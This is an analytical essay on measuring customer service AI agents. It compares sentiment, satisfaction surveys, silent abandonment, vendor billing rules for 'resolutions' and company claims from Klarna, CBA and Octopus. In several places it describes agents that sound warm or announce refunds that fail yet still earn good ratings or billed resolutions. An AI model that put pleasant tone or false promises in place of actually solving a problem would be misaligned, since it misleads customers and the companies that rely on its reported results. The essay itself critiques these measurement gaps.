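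The rate of repeat contacts was 43% over seven days in the experiment with the AI agent and 38% over three days in the one with suggestions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Among the highest-rated workers, the estimated increase was concentrated in the first ten minutes, with little change between ten minutes and three days. A customer who comes back after five minutes may not have finished the first conversation. A company could learn more by separating these customers from those who return days later with a different problem, such as a promised refund that never came.

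### Sentiment and repeat complaints at a meal company

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer service workers at a meal-delivery subscription company. The experiment covered 138 workers and more than 250,000 chats, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Workers started getting the suggestions on different dates from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. They replied 22% faster with the AI, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest increase in empathy.

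Customers' sentiment at the end of the chat also improved, by about 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. The experiment's two main outcomes, speed and sentiment, therefore both improved, but neither shows whether customers got what they needed.

When customers complained about a recurring problem, workers with the AI gave them much more information and slightly more empathy, but no more solutions. In one case, a customer kept getting the wrong deliveries because the company had opened a new fulfillment center. The AI could identify the cause, and the worker offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

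According to the Harvard summary, sentiment "barely improved" for repeat complaints. The estimates in the appendices are less stark, with gains of about 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.41 for customers who wanted to cancel. The first estimate is also imprecise. Sentiment may have improved noticeably even though the workers offered no better solution.

Some of the gain among customers who wanted to cancel came from offering them alternatives. One customer wanted to leave because of dietary restrictions, and the AI suggested a low-fat plan. That may be what the customer needed, but a company that counts happier messages as successes should also check whether people who still want to cancel can do so.

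Zhang and Narayandas also compared how strongly each kind of message was associated with final sentiment. The table shows how much sentiment differed for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each score.

| Worker's messages | Difference in customer's final sentiment |
|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.378 |
| Information | +0.270 |
| Solutions | +0.076 |

Customer sentiment was about five times as strongly associated with empathy as with solutions. This is some of the best evidence from live service that warm messages can make customers sound happy whether or not they get a solution. But the researchers didn't randomly assign empathy, so workers may have been kinder to pleasant customers who would have ended the chat cheerfully anyway.

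The empathy scores are also rough, because a small Llama model assigned them. Under its instructions, a simple "thank you" wasn't empathetic enough, yet in one of the examples it was given, "Thank you. Let me check that here. One moment." was labeled as empathetic. Some of the apparent effect of empathy may therefore come from routine politeness.

The researchers found that customers' sentiment could improve when workers took longer to reply. Many customers had first dealt with a separate chatbot that didn't understand them, and when a worker then answered very quickly, they suspected they were still talking to a machine. There is no obvious reason why the delay would have solved more problems.

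### More problems solved per hour

An assistant can also help a company solve more problems without solving a larger share of them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers as their employer introduced AI suggestions. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour with these suggestions. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

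Most workers got access to the assistant between October 2020 and January 2021, according to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). The order in which they got it depended largely on the company's capacity to schedule them, and the researchers treat that order as close to random. Like the meal company's assistant, this one is much older than the AI that companies use now.

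Resolutions per hour combine two quantities:

resolutions per hour = chats per hour × share of chats resolved.

If a worker goes from 3 chats an hour to 3.45 and still resolves 80% of them, resolutions per hour rise by 15%, from 2.4 to 2.76, but an individual customer is no more likely to get a solution. That seems to be roughly what happened here, since Ni and colleagues report that the study found little average change in the resolution rate or customer satisfaction.

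Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in their 2023 working paper that the sentiment of customers' language improved. Satisfaction scores didn't move with it, even though companies often use one measure as a substitute for the other. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. A company that counted requests for a manager as a sign of failure would have seen an improvement, although workers were resolving about the same share of problems as before.

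## What conversation records and company counts show

A company's chat records cover far more customers than an experiment can, but they include few ratings and seldom show whether the company solved the problem. In a study of 70,450 support conversations, fewer than 6% had a rating, and customers who seemed satisfied were about three times as likely to leave one as customers who didn't. Many people stop writing, and some vendors of AI agents count their silence as a resolution and charge for it. Both the uneven ratings and this way of counting can make an agent look more successful than it is, whatever its tone. The study offers little evidence about warmth itself, because it measured the customers' tone, not the agents'.

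### How customers sounded and how they rated the service

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) analyzed conversations between November 2025 and April 2026 from an online fundraising platform that used Intercom's software. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis, and the study favors the firm's method over ordinary sentiment scores. Some of the platform's agents were evidently bots, since one customer complained that the agent "should have sent me to a human faster", but the results don't separate bots from employees.

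GPT-5.4 read each conversation several times, with different instructions each time. It labeled the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative, estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and noted whether the customer had reported a specific problem. It did not see the customers' own ratings, which existed for only 3,911 conversations (5.55%). The table compares the two measures with those ratings, counting 1 to 3 as low.

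| | Sentiment | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share of low ratings it caught | 30% | 31% |
| Share of its warnings that were correct | 29% | 51% |

Estimated satisfaction was the better measure, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. But both measures missed about 70% of the low ratings. Of the 355 customers who gave a 1, 2 or 3, the model classified about 245 as satisfied. It correctly classified 91% of all ratings as favorable or unfavorable, but labeling every customer satisfied would have been equally accurate, because 91% of the ratings were a 4 or 5.

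Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of all conversations. In nearly all of these, the customer sounded neutral or negative but seemed satisfied. Someone describing a failed payment has little reason to sound cheerful, even if the agent fixes it. A company that measures satisfaction by tone would therefore underestimate it more often than overestimate it.

Potteiger found the opposite combination, a positive tone with low estimated satisfaction, in comparatively few conversations. The published counts imply fewer than 500, or under 1% of the total. This is evidence against the idea that cheerful messages often hide an unhappy customer. However, the same model estimated both tone and satisfaction from the same text, so it would probably have rated a customer who hid their disappointment well as both positive and satisfied.

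The study also can't show whether warm agents got better ratings. The model labeled the agents' tone as well, but Potteiger reports no results for it.

No one checked whether the platform had solved the customers' problems either. In the largest group, 43,704 conversations, customers reported a problem and still seemed satisfied, which Potteiger calls "tolerated friction". Their problems weren't necessarily left unresolved. One customer in this group asked how to delete a duplicate campaign and find a QR code, and rated the conversation a 5. People usually contact support because they have a problem, and the model recorded that they mentioned it but not what happened next.

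Using ratings as the standard has the same limitation, since a customer may give a 5 to a false promise.

### Polite customers who gave a 1

Some customers were courteous throughout and then gave the lowest rating. One wrote a few civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and rated the conversation a 1, calling it "too convoluted". Another had paid the same donation twice, asked for a refund and sent proof. The model estimated this customer's satisfaction at 4 out of 5, but the actual rating was a 1, with the comment "A definite run around."

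In other cases, the model estimated satisfaction at 3 and the customers gave a 1. Their comments included "I gave up" and "no help has been provided as yet".

Potteiger chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The software also labeled the customers' tone as neutral rather than positive, though a manager watching sentiment would still have had no reason to look at these chats.

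These customers knew that they hadn't got what they needed, and they gave low ratings even though the exchanges were courteous. They belong in the dissatisfied and unresolved group. But if the customer with the double donation had skipped the survey, the company would have had only a polite transcript and an estimated score of 4 out of 5.

Tone might still matter. Potteiger cites psychological research showing that people's overall ratings depend heavily on their mood at the time and on the most intense and final moments of an experience. An agent that ends with a warm message and a promise could therefore get higher ratings, though the study didn't compare different endings.

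### Who answers the survey

Potteiger describes the customers who left ratings as somewhat more positive than the rest, but the paper's counts imply a large difference. The model classified 11,509 customers as unsatisfied, and 218 of them (1.9%) left a rating, compared with about 3,690 (6.3%) of the roughly 58,900 it classified as satisfied.

Some of this difference may come from how the platform asked for ratings. For instance, frustrated customers might have left before the request appeared. The phone company chats that Crolic and colleagues examined had a similar but smaller problem, as angrier customers were somewhat less likely to leave a rating.

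In an invented example, a shop has 10,000 contacts in a month and resolves 6,000 of them. Of the customers whose problem was solved, 6% answer the survey and 95% are satisfied. Of the others, 2% answer the survey and 40% are satisfied, perhaps because they liked the agent or believed a false promise.

| | Resolved | Unresolved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers who answer the survey | 360 | 80 | 440 |
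| Favorable ratings | 342 | 32 | 374 |
| Favorable share of ratings | 95% | 40% | 85% |

The shop reports a CSAT of 85% and has a resolution rate of 60%. If every customer had answered, 5,700 of those with solved problems and 1,600 of those with unsolved problems would have given a favorable rating, and the CSAT would have been 73%. Uneven response rates therefore account for 12 points of the 25-point gap between CSAT and resolution rate. The other 13 points arise because 1,600 customers were satisfied without a solution, while 300 were dissatisfied despite having one.

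The shop can't see any of this in its survey results. Only 32 of the 1,600 satisfied but unresolved customers gave a rating, and nothing distinguishes their 4s and 5s from the other 342. Without assumptions about the 9,560 customers who didn't respond, the shop can conclude from the survey only that between 4% and 99% of all customers were satisfied.

A warmer agent could raise the score in this example in two ways. If it raised satisfaction among customers with unsolved problems from 40% to 60%, CSAT would rise from 85% to 89%. It could also make those customers less inclined to complain. If 1% of them answered the survey instead of 2%, CSAT would rise to almost 90%, even though no customers were happier and the shop solved no more problems.

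Uneven response rates can also lower an agent's score. If the two rates were reversed, so that customers with unsolved problems answered 6% of the time and the others 2%, CSAT would be only 58%. A company's own survey may not have the same bias as the fundraising platform's.

### Customers who leave without a word

Customers who ignore a survey may still have said something at the end of the chat, unlike those who leave silently. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg (2023), in *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers*, studied one form of silent exit, in which people waiting to chat with an employee leave without closing the window. The system still assigns them to an employee, who writes to them after they have left.

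The researchers had data from fifty Western companies. Some didn't let customers write until an employee was available. There, customers who left without closing the chat were easy to identify afterward because they had never written about their problem. They made up between 3% and 59% of customers, far more than the 1% to 12% who closed the chat.

The other companies let customers describe their problem while they waited. If a customer didn't respond to an employee's answer, they may have left before it arrived, or read it and then left. Between 3% and 70% of customers at these companies were in this uncertain group, with an average of 22%. Those figures are upper limits on silent exits from the queue, since employees did serve some of these customers.

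Castellanos and colleagues used the text of chats and other details from one telecommunications company to estimate how many customers had given up waiting. The uncertain group made up 24.4% of conversations, and an estimated 52% of these silent customers had left without seeing an answer, while the rest had received one. As far as the researchers know, every company counts all of these customers as served. At this company, that would misclassify about one conversation in eight.

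These percentages don't apply directly to bots, because a bot usually answers within seconds and customers have no queue to abandon. The study was also about waiting rather than tone, so it offers no evidence on whether friendliness makes people more likely to leave quietly.

The difficulty of interpreting silence does carry over. Castellanos and colleagues note that companies face the same uncertainty with voice assistants and automated phone menus, and cite earlier research in which 17% of customers failed to get what they needed from a self-service system. Queues also return when a bot hands a chat to an employee, and the customer may leave before anyone picks it up.

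Sentiment analysis doesn't help much with these customers because they write so little. Potteiger excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, which would omit anyone who asked one question, got one answer and left.

### When silence counts as a resolution

Vendors that charge for each resolution have to decide how to count customers who stop replying. Four large vendors count them differently, although two now have the same owner. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom, in September 2026, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026).

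Fin has the simplest rule for counting resolutions. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that the software records a "confirmed resolution" if the customer responds to its last answer with something like "Ok thanks". The company using Fin pays $0.99 for each confirmed or assumed resolution. According to Fin's help page, the software records an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence, and the company pays even if the customer left frustrated with the answer.

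Under the rule, the company doesn't pay if Fin detects frustration and hands the chat to an employee. It also doesn't pay if the customer stops replying after a clarifying question, because Fin hasn't given an answer yet. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge. As the rule is worded, the charge would stand if the customer telephoned instead.

Other parts of the rule are harder to defend. Sher describes a setting that makes Fin collect information from customers before it passes them to an employee. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying before giving the details, Fin still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it, even though the customer has explicitly said that the bot's answer wasn't enough.

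Fin can also get credit for work that an employee finishes. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum thread started by a business customer, bosbeest, Intercom's staff first said that an employee's reply would cancel the charge, then corrected themselves. The business pays unless its customer asks for further help, even if an employee has stepped in without being asked.

Counting "Ok thanks" as confirmation is also risky. The fundraising platform customer whose refund wouldn't go through thanked the agent before giving it a 1. If Fin had handled that chat and its last message had been an answer, the thanks would have counted as a confirmed resolution. A friendly agent may well get more thanks than a brisk one, so tone could directly raise the resolution rate, although nobody has published a test of this.

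Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution by its Help Agent, according to Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*. When it announced the product in June 2026, Salesforce promised that companies wouldn't pay if the customer "walks away unhappy". The detailed rule is less generous. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, explained it to Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session counts as a resolution if it meets three conditions:

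1. The customer and the agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages.
2. The customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative.
3. Either the session ends without escalation to a person, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

A customer who leaves without giving feedback therefore counts as resolved once the session expires, after two hours in a text chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why". In practice, the promise about unhappy customers covers only those who say they are unhappy or ask for a person.

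As the third condition is written, positive feedback can make a session count as a paid resolution even though the customer had to go to an employee. If a warm tone leads to favorable feedback, it could affect the bill as well as the satisfaction score.

According to its help page, Zendesk also has a language model read the conversation after 72 hours without a reply and judge whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. A conversation that passes becomes a "verified resolution", which the company pays for, while one that fails becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. This is stricter than Zendesk's 2024 rule, which could count a conversation as resolved if the bot shared a help article, the customer clicked on it, and an AI check found the reply relevant.

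But the published rate has become less strict. Zendesk (2026) announced in May that its automated resolution rate would include contained resolutions as well as verified ones:

old rate = verified / all conversations

new rate = (contained + verified) / all conversations.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 conversations, 100 contain only small talk, 300 go to an employee, 150 are contained and 450 are verified. Counting contained conversations as resolved raises the rate from 45% to 60%, although the agent is doing the same work. The 150 added conversations failed Zendesk's own test of whether the customer got a satisfactory answer. Zendesk told companies that they might notice an increase, and it recalculated up to two years of past results. The dashboard still shows the two kinds of resolution separately, so managers can work out the old figure.

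Ada also has a language model assess conversations after they end. Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* explains that chats close after 24 hours of silence and emails after 72. The model then marks a conversation as resolved only if the agent's help was relevant, accurate and safe, and the customer didn't go to an employee. Since February 2025, the model has taken into account the software tools the agent used, as well as the company's help articles, when assessing accuracy. That may give it more information than Zendesk's grader, which evaluates the text of the conversation.

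Resolution rates depend heavily on what counts as a resolution. Ada's *What is automated resolution?* (2026) reports that, on the same conversations at more than 350 deployments, containment averages about 72% and automated resolution about 52%. Ada sells its product partly on this contrast, and its own software produced the lower figure. If that figure is roughly right, more than a quarter of the contained conversations didn't meet Ada's standard for resolution. A vendor with a looser rule could count them all as resolutions. Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed*, for instance, defines a resolution as any conversation that the AI handles without escalation, which is the same as containment.

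The table applies the four rules to two invented customers. One gets a useless answer after a short exchange and leaves without replying. The other, the customer with the double charge, thanks the agent for a refund that never went through.

| Vendor | Useless answer, then silence | Thanks for a refund that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | Resolved, and the company pays | Resolved, and the company pays |
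| Salesforce | Resolved, and the company pays | Resolved, and the company pays |
| Zendesk | Probably contained: free, but included in the rate | Probably verified, and the company pays |
| Ada | Probably not resolved | Probably resolved, unless the grader notices the failed refund |

Reading the transcript helps with the silent customer, because a useless answer is often visible in the text. It helps much less with the failed refund, where the conversation looks like a success. A grader can miss this kind of error even with a record of the agent's actions, as the Amazon researchers' judge did when it gave full marks to the conversation about purple T-shirts.

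Graders also make more obvious mistakes. In early testing with GPT-4, Ada's grader agreed with a human reader 80% to 90% of the time, according to OpenAI. In notes on a later update, Ada mentions false positives, in which the grader judged a conversation resolved although the user had said otherwise. Ada now reports an error margin of 0.06% for the resolution rate, but many individual labels could still be wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

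### Who gains from a generous count

The argument for charging per resolution is that the vendor earns more when its agent solves problems. But if a customer's silence counts as a resolution, the vendor also earns more when customers give up quietly. *Unpacking AI agent pricing* (Lidin, 2025) compares this model with charging for every conversation. In the post, Ada favors charging per conversation and calls counting disengagement as success "abandonment with a different label".

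Ada has a commercial interest in this argument. Most of its customers pay per conversation, although some large companies pay per resolution, according to *Ada Chatbot Pricing and Review* (2026), a post by HappyRobot, another vendor. A vendor that charges per conversation has no reason to exaggerate resolutions on the bill, but it also gets paid for failures. It may still want a high resolution rate to show prospective buyers.

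The company using the agent has mixed incentives too. It pays Fin or Salesforce for some customers who left in frustration, so it has a reason to dispute generous counts of resolved conversations. But a high resolution rate makes the manager who bought the agent look good, and an employee's time usually costs more than the $0.99 or $2 fee. The manager may therefore have little reason to investigate customers who go silent unless they come back or cancel.

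When people give up on a curt bot, those conversations also count as assumed resolutions, so a high rate under these rules is not evidence that warmth hides unresolved problems. To test whether warmth adds to the count, a vendor could randomly vary the agent's tone and compare how many assumed resolutions later turn into phone calls or complaints.

### Points for empathy

Besides relying on customers and billing records, many companies have a supervisor or an LLM judge grade chats with a quality scorecard, a list of questions with points attached. The questions often cover manners as well as substance, such as whether the agent greeted the customer, checked their identity, acknowledged their frustration and gave correct information.

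Because the points are added together, points for sympathy can make up for an unsolved problem. This invented scorecard compares a warm agent that announces a refund that fails with a plain agent that issues the refund without a greeting or any sympathy.

| Item | Points available | Warm agent, refund fails | Plain agent, refund succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the customer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks identity | 15 | 15 | 15 |
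| Shows empathy | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Explains clearly | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Applies the right policy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Resolves the problem | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The warm agent scores 10 points higher even though the reviewer knows the refund failed. If the reviewer sees only the transcript, the warm agent gets all 100 points. A company could correct the ranking by giving more weight to resolution, but only if the reviewer can tell whether the refund went through.

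Empathy items made more sense when companies wrote them for employees. A tired employee may forget to sound sympathetic, so the item distinguishes good chats from careless ones. An LLM can easily add a sympathetic sentence to every reply. Every chat then earns the same 20 points, and the item no longer helps a supervisor find the bad ones. The item also raises the AI's average score relative to employees who solve as many problems but apologize less often.

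Companies still have good reasons to assess how an agent treats people. Sad customers in Crolic's experiments rated the humanlike bot higher, and an agent that is rude to someone in distress has failed in a way that a payment record won't show. A company can require good manners without letting them make up for a wrong answer. Ada's resolution rule does this by including respectful treatment in its safety criterion. An agent can fail for rudeness alone, and it must also be relevant and accurate to pass.

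## Company reports and customer surveys

Companies that publish satisfaction scores for their service bots usually report that the bots score as well as their employees or better. Research firms' surveys of the public are much less favorable. Both can be accurate because they cover different people, times and service interactions. Neither shows how many problems the bots solved, and neither isolates the effect of tone, since no company or survey firm compared a warm bot with a plain one. The closest evidence is a survey in which customers rated AI agents as friendly, but those with unsolved problems were still dissatisfied.

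### Klarna's bot and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, launched a service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the results of the first month. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Its satisfaction score was "on par with human agents", repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

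The fall in repeat inquiries is the best evidence here that the bot solved problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the drop could be from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%. A month is also a short time for customers to notice missing refunds.

The satisfaction claim depends on which questions the bot handled. In this invented example, the bot does worse than employees on both simple and difficult questions, but it receives more of the simple ones.

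| Type of question | Satisfied with the bot | Satisfied with employees | Share of the bot's chats | Share of employees' chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 85% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Difficult | 50% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| All | 78% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

A company with these results could truthfully report that its bot was on par with its employees. Klarna's chats probably divided roughly this way. A spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, told the trade news site CX Dive in 2025 that "AI solves the easy stuff". Easier questions would also explain part of the difference between 2 minutes and 11.

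In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (republished in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He also wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

The remark is ambiguous, though much of the coverage treated it as an admission that the bot had failed. Siemiatkowski also promised investment in "the quality of the human support", and the new recruits were eventually supposed to replace a few thousand outsourced agents, so the "lower quality" may have referred partly to those agents' work. The pilot had only two workers at the time, and the bot still handled two thirds of inquiries. Siemiatkowski later said that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving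 AI more work, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site.

Nordstrom explained the hiring by saying, "AI gives us speed. Talent gives us empathy." If that is right, Klarna's bot kept its satisfaction score by being quick but lacked warmth. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the bot couldn't handle more complicated questions.

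Klarna repeated in November 2025 that satisfaction with the bot was "on-par" with that for human agents. It also announced a net promoter score of 73, which is the percentage of customers who would strongly recommend the company minus the percentage who wouldn't recommend it. The score covers all of Klarna, so customers who like paying later can raise it without contacting support.

Klarna said that by then the bot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had still risen 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million, though revenue grew faster, by 26%.

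Klarna's workload figures are hard to reconcile. At launch, the company equated the bot's 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 each. In 2025, Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with the work of about 800 people, or about 1,600 each. Klarna may have counted chats the first time and customers' problems the second, in which case some problems took more than one chat. The bot may also have been handling longer cases by 2025.

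### Commonwealth Bank's disputed call volumes

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot that triages calls to its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank justified the bot by saying the bot had reduced call volumes by about 2,000 a week.

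But employees said call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank let the workers keep their jobs, move to other ones or leave voluntarily. In a statement quoted in Crozier's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (2025), the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

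Both accounts of the calls could be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week off employees while demand grew by 3,000 calls, the bank could claim a reduction even though employees were busier. To settle the matter, someone would need to estimate how many calls employees would have received without the bot.

Even the bank's own figure looks small for 45 jobs. It is about 44 calls a week per job, or about nine per working day. At ten minutes a call, that is an hour and a half of work a day.

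A fall in calls to employees has the same weakness as containment, since callers who hang up on the bot also count toward it. The bank's reversal shows that it had misjudged how many employees it needed, but it doesn't show how many callers had unsolved problems or whether the bot sounded friendly to them.

### Octopus Energy's AI emails

Octopus Energy, Britain's largest energy supplier, has twice reported that customers preferred emails written by AI to those written by its employees. In 2023 its chief executive, Greg Jackson, reported customer satisfaction of 80% for the AI and 65% for trained workers, according to TheWrap's *AI Satisfies Customers Better than Human Customer Support, CEO Says*.

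"AI-written" can mean different things at Octopus. Kraken, which makes the company's service software, says AI gives employees a first draft for 60% of service emails. An employee who checks a draft can correct a wrong date or take an action promised in it. If employees checked the emails in the 2023 comparison, those emails are evidence about AI and employees working together.

The AI's warmth particularly impressed Jackson. Industrial News' *Generative AI has 'turbocharged the power of the human'* reports that the first AI-written email Jackson saw was to a customer whose ill health made it hard to pay the bills. It began by saying that "there are more important things to worry about than your energy bills". This is kind, but someone in debt also needs to know whether they can pay later or in smaller amounts. Jackson praised the opening and the ending and didn't mention the rest of the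 email.

Octopus Energy (2026) made a newer, more careful comparison. For three months, it tested an assistant called Arlo on routine questions, such as payment dates and tariff renewals. Arlo handled about 8,000 emails a week, 4% of the total, and labeled its replies as AI-written. Customer satisfaction was 76% for Arlo's replies and 72% for comparable replies from employees. Arlo never dealt with vulnerable customers, so the person with the health problems would now get a human reply.

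The four-point difference is probably not due to chance. Arlo handled roughly 100,000 emails, so even if customers rated only 1% of them, there would be about 1,000 ratings. With that many ratings on each side, the margin of error on the difference would be just under four points, and a higher response rate would shrink it. The difference could still come from which customers chose to leave ratings, or from reply speed. Of the two customers quoted in the announcement, one praised the quick reply and the other praised the accurate information. Neither mentioned a friendly tone.

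A correct answer usually resolves a routine question, but a customer who gets the wrong payment date may rate the reply before noticing the error.

Outside organizations also assess Octopus, and their results depend on what they measure. Octopus Energy reports that 86% of its customers were satisfied with its customer service in a national survey by the energy regulator, Ofgem, the highest score of any supplier. *Octopus Energy customer service*, from the consumer charity Citizens Advice, scores suppliers on complaints, waiting times and the commitments they have signed up to. It gives Octopus 3.4 out of 5 and ranks it seventh. Both assessments cover the whole company and don't measure its AI separately.

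The table lists what each of the three companies reported about its bot.

| Company | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Satisfaction relative to employees, change in repeat inquiries, time per chat, share of chats, savings | Actual satisfaction scores, number of ratings, time allowed for a repeat inquiry, outcomes checked against accounts |
| Commonwealth Bank | Change in call volume | Satisfaction, repeat calls, resolution |
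| Octopus Energy | Satisfaction with AI and employees, number and share of emails | Number of ratings, repeat emails, resolution |

Comparisons can also leave out the customers whom the bot couldn't help. Lunar, a Nordic bank, says that 80% of its service sessions end without involving an employee and that 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating. In *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026), its technology chief says this is higher than when people answered everything. But the old score included difficult cases, many of which are now presumably among the 20% that go to an employee. The score could have risen just because those cases are no longer counted.

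### What customers tell survey firms

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 private and business customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% said access to a person was essential when companies use generative AI in customer service.

People's stated intentions can be a poor guide to their behavior. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7%, or about 250 people, had used one in their latest service contact. Gartner blames past disappointments for the gap, though some respondents may have had no chatbot available. The 27% who say they would never go back are also stating an intention, and some of them will find that the bot is the only service open late at night.

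If many customers do stay away, a company's repeat contact rate could fall as its bot gets worse. Gartner reports that people in the survey were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot in their latest contact. The company gets no rating for the help those outside tools give.

The most widely quoted figure comes from a larger survey by Qualtrics, which sells software for collecting customer feedback. The company questioned more than 20,000 people in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. Qualtrics calls this a failure rate and says it is almost four times the rate for AI in general.

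Whether customers see a benefit from AI support is a different question from whether their problem was resolved. According to CX Dive, about one in five people said that AI support "did not provide any benefit at all", so about four in five saw some benefit. Someone who received a refund might report no benefit if an employee would have been just as quick. Someone else might report a benefit because the AI was available at night, even though the refund never came. In the same survey, 79% of customers said they were satisfied with the companies they dealt with, about 3 percentage points more than the year before.

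An opinion piece by Qualtrics' president in Fortune (2026) and Small's *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) have since repeated the one-in-five figure. Both cite the result of the same survey, so they are not separate evidence of widespread failure.

Qualtrics also asked what people do after a bad experience with a company. Only 29% tell the company directly, down 7.5 points since 2021, while 30% tell no one, up 9 points. Qualtrics has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells ways to detect dissatisfaction that customers don't report, but the finding agrees with the low response rates in companies' own records.

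Other vendors' surveys are less useful. CX Dive cites one by Five9, a seller of contact-center software, in which 86% of customers said empathy and human connection mattered more for excellent service than a quick response. The survey question compared empathy with speed, so it can't be used to tell whether customers would prefer a sympathetic agent to one that fixes the problem. In the airport experiment, problem-solving raised satisfaction, while extra sympathy did not.

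### Friendly agents and unsolved problems

A second Qualtrics survey addresses tone more directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, the company asked 7,001 people in seven countries about their latest customer service interaction. Respondents rated the agent's friendliness, knowledge and understanding of the problem, apparently out of 5. Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026) reports these averages.

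| | Friendliness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| All channels | 4.36 | 4.16 |
| AI | 4.41 | 4.08 |

AI tied with social media for the highest friendliness score of any channel, and it had the widest gap between friendliness and understanding. Qualtrics concludes that AI agents are polite but often don't understand the customer's problem.

However, the differences between AI and the average are tiny. Qualtrics doesn't say how many of the 7,001 people had dealt with an AI agent. If it was 7%, as in Gartner's survey, that would be about 500 people, and an average from 500 people could easily be off by 0.09 points, which is more than either difference in the table.

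When the agent hadn't resolved the issue, scores for understanding were 37% lower (2.78 instead of 4.44), scores for knowledge were 34% lower, and scores for friendliness were only 20% lower. People can evidently find an agent fairly friendly and still know that it didn't help. Their overall satisfaction averaged 2.83, so the friendliness didn't make up for the unresolved problem.

This counts against the idea that a friendly manner keeps ratings high after a failure, at least when customers know about it. It doesn't cover people who believed a false promise, because they would have told Qualtrics that the agent resolved their problem. Many customers could also have been satisfied despite the low average. If 61% of the people with unsolved problems gave a 4 and the rest gave a 1, the average would still be 2.83.

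The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many problems agents left unsolved. If every issue was either resolved or not, and u is the unresolved share, then

4.16 = (1 − u) × 4.44 + u × 2.78,

which gives u = 17%. If AI's lower score for understanding came entirely from more unsolved problems, the same equation with 4.08 gives 22%. That is a modest difference, and it relies on customers' own view of what counted as resolved.

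Qualtrics names lack of understanding as the leading cause of unresolved issues, but its survey can't establish that. A customer who is refused a refund may say the agent didn't understand, even if it did and the policy ruled out the refund. The outcome may also affect how friendly customers judge the agent to be, so some of the 20% drop could come from customers who rated a pleasant agent as less friendly because they didn't get their money back.

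### How good ratings and poor survey results can both be true

A company's rating usually concerns one contact, while a survey may ask about everything a person remembers. Suppose a bot fails in 10% of chats, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that a customer has had at least one bad chat after n chats is

1 − 0.9^n.

CX Dive reports that a survey by Verint, which sells customer service software, found that more than two thirds of customers had had a bad chatbot experience. That could be true even if nine in ten chats go well. If each chat has a 10% chance of going badly, a customer has a 41% chance of at least one bad experience after five chats and a 69% chance after eleven.

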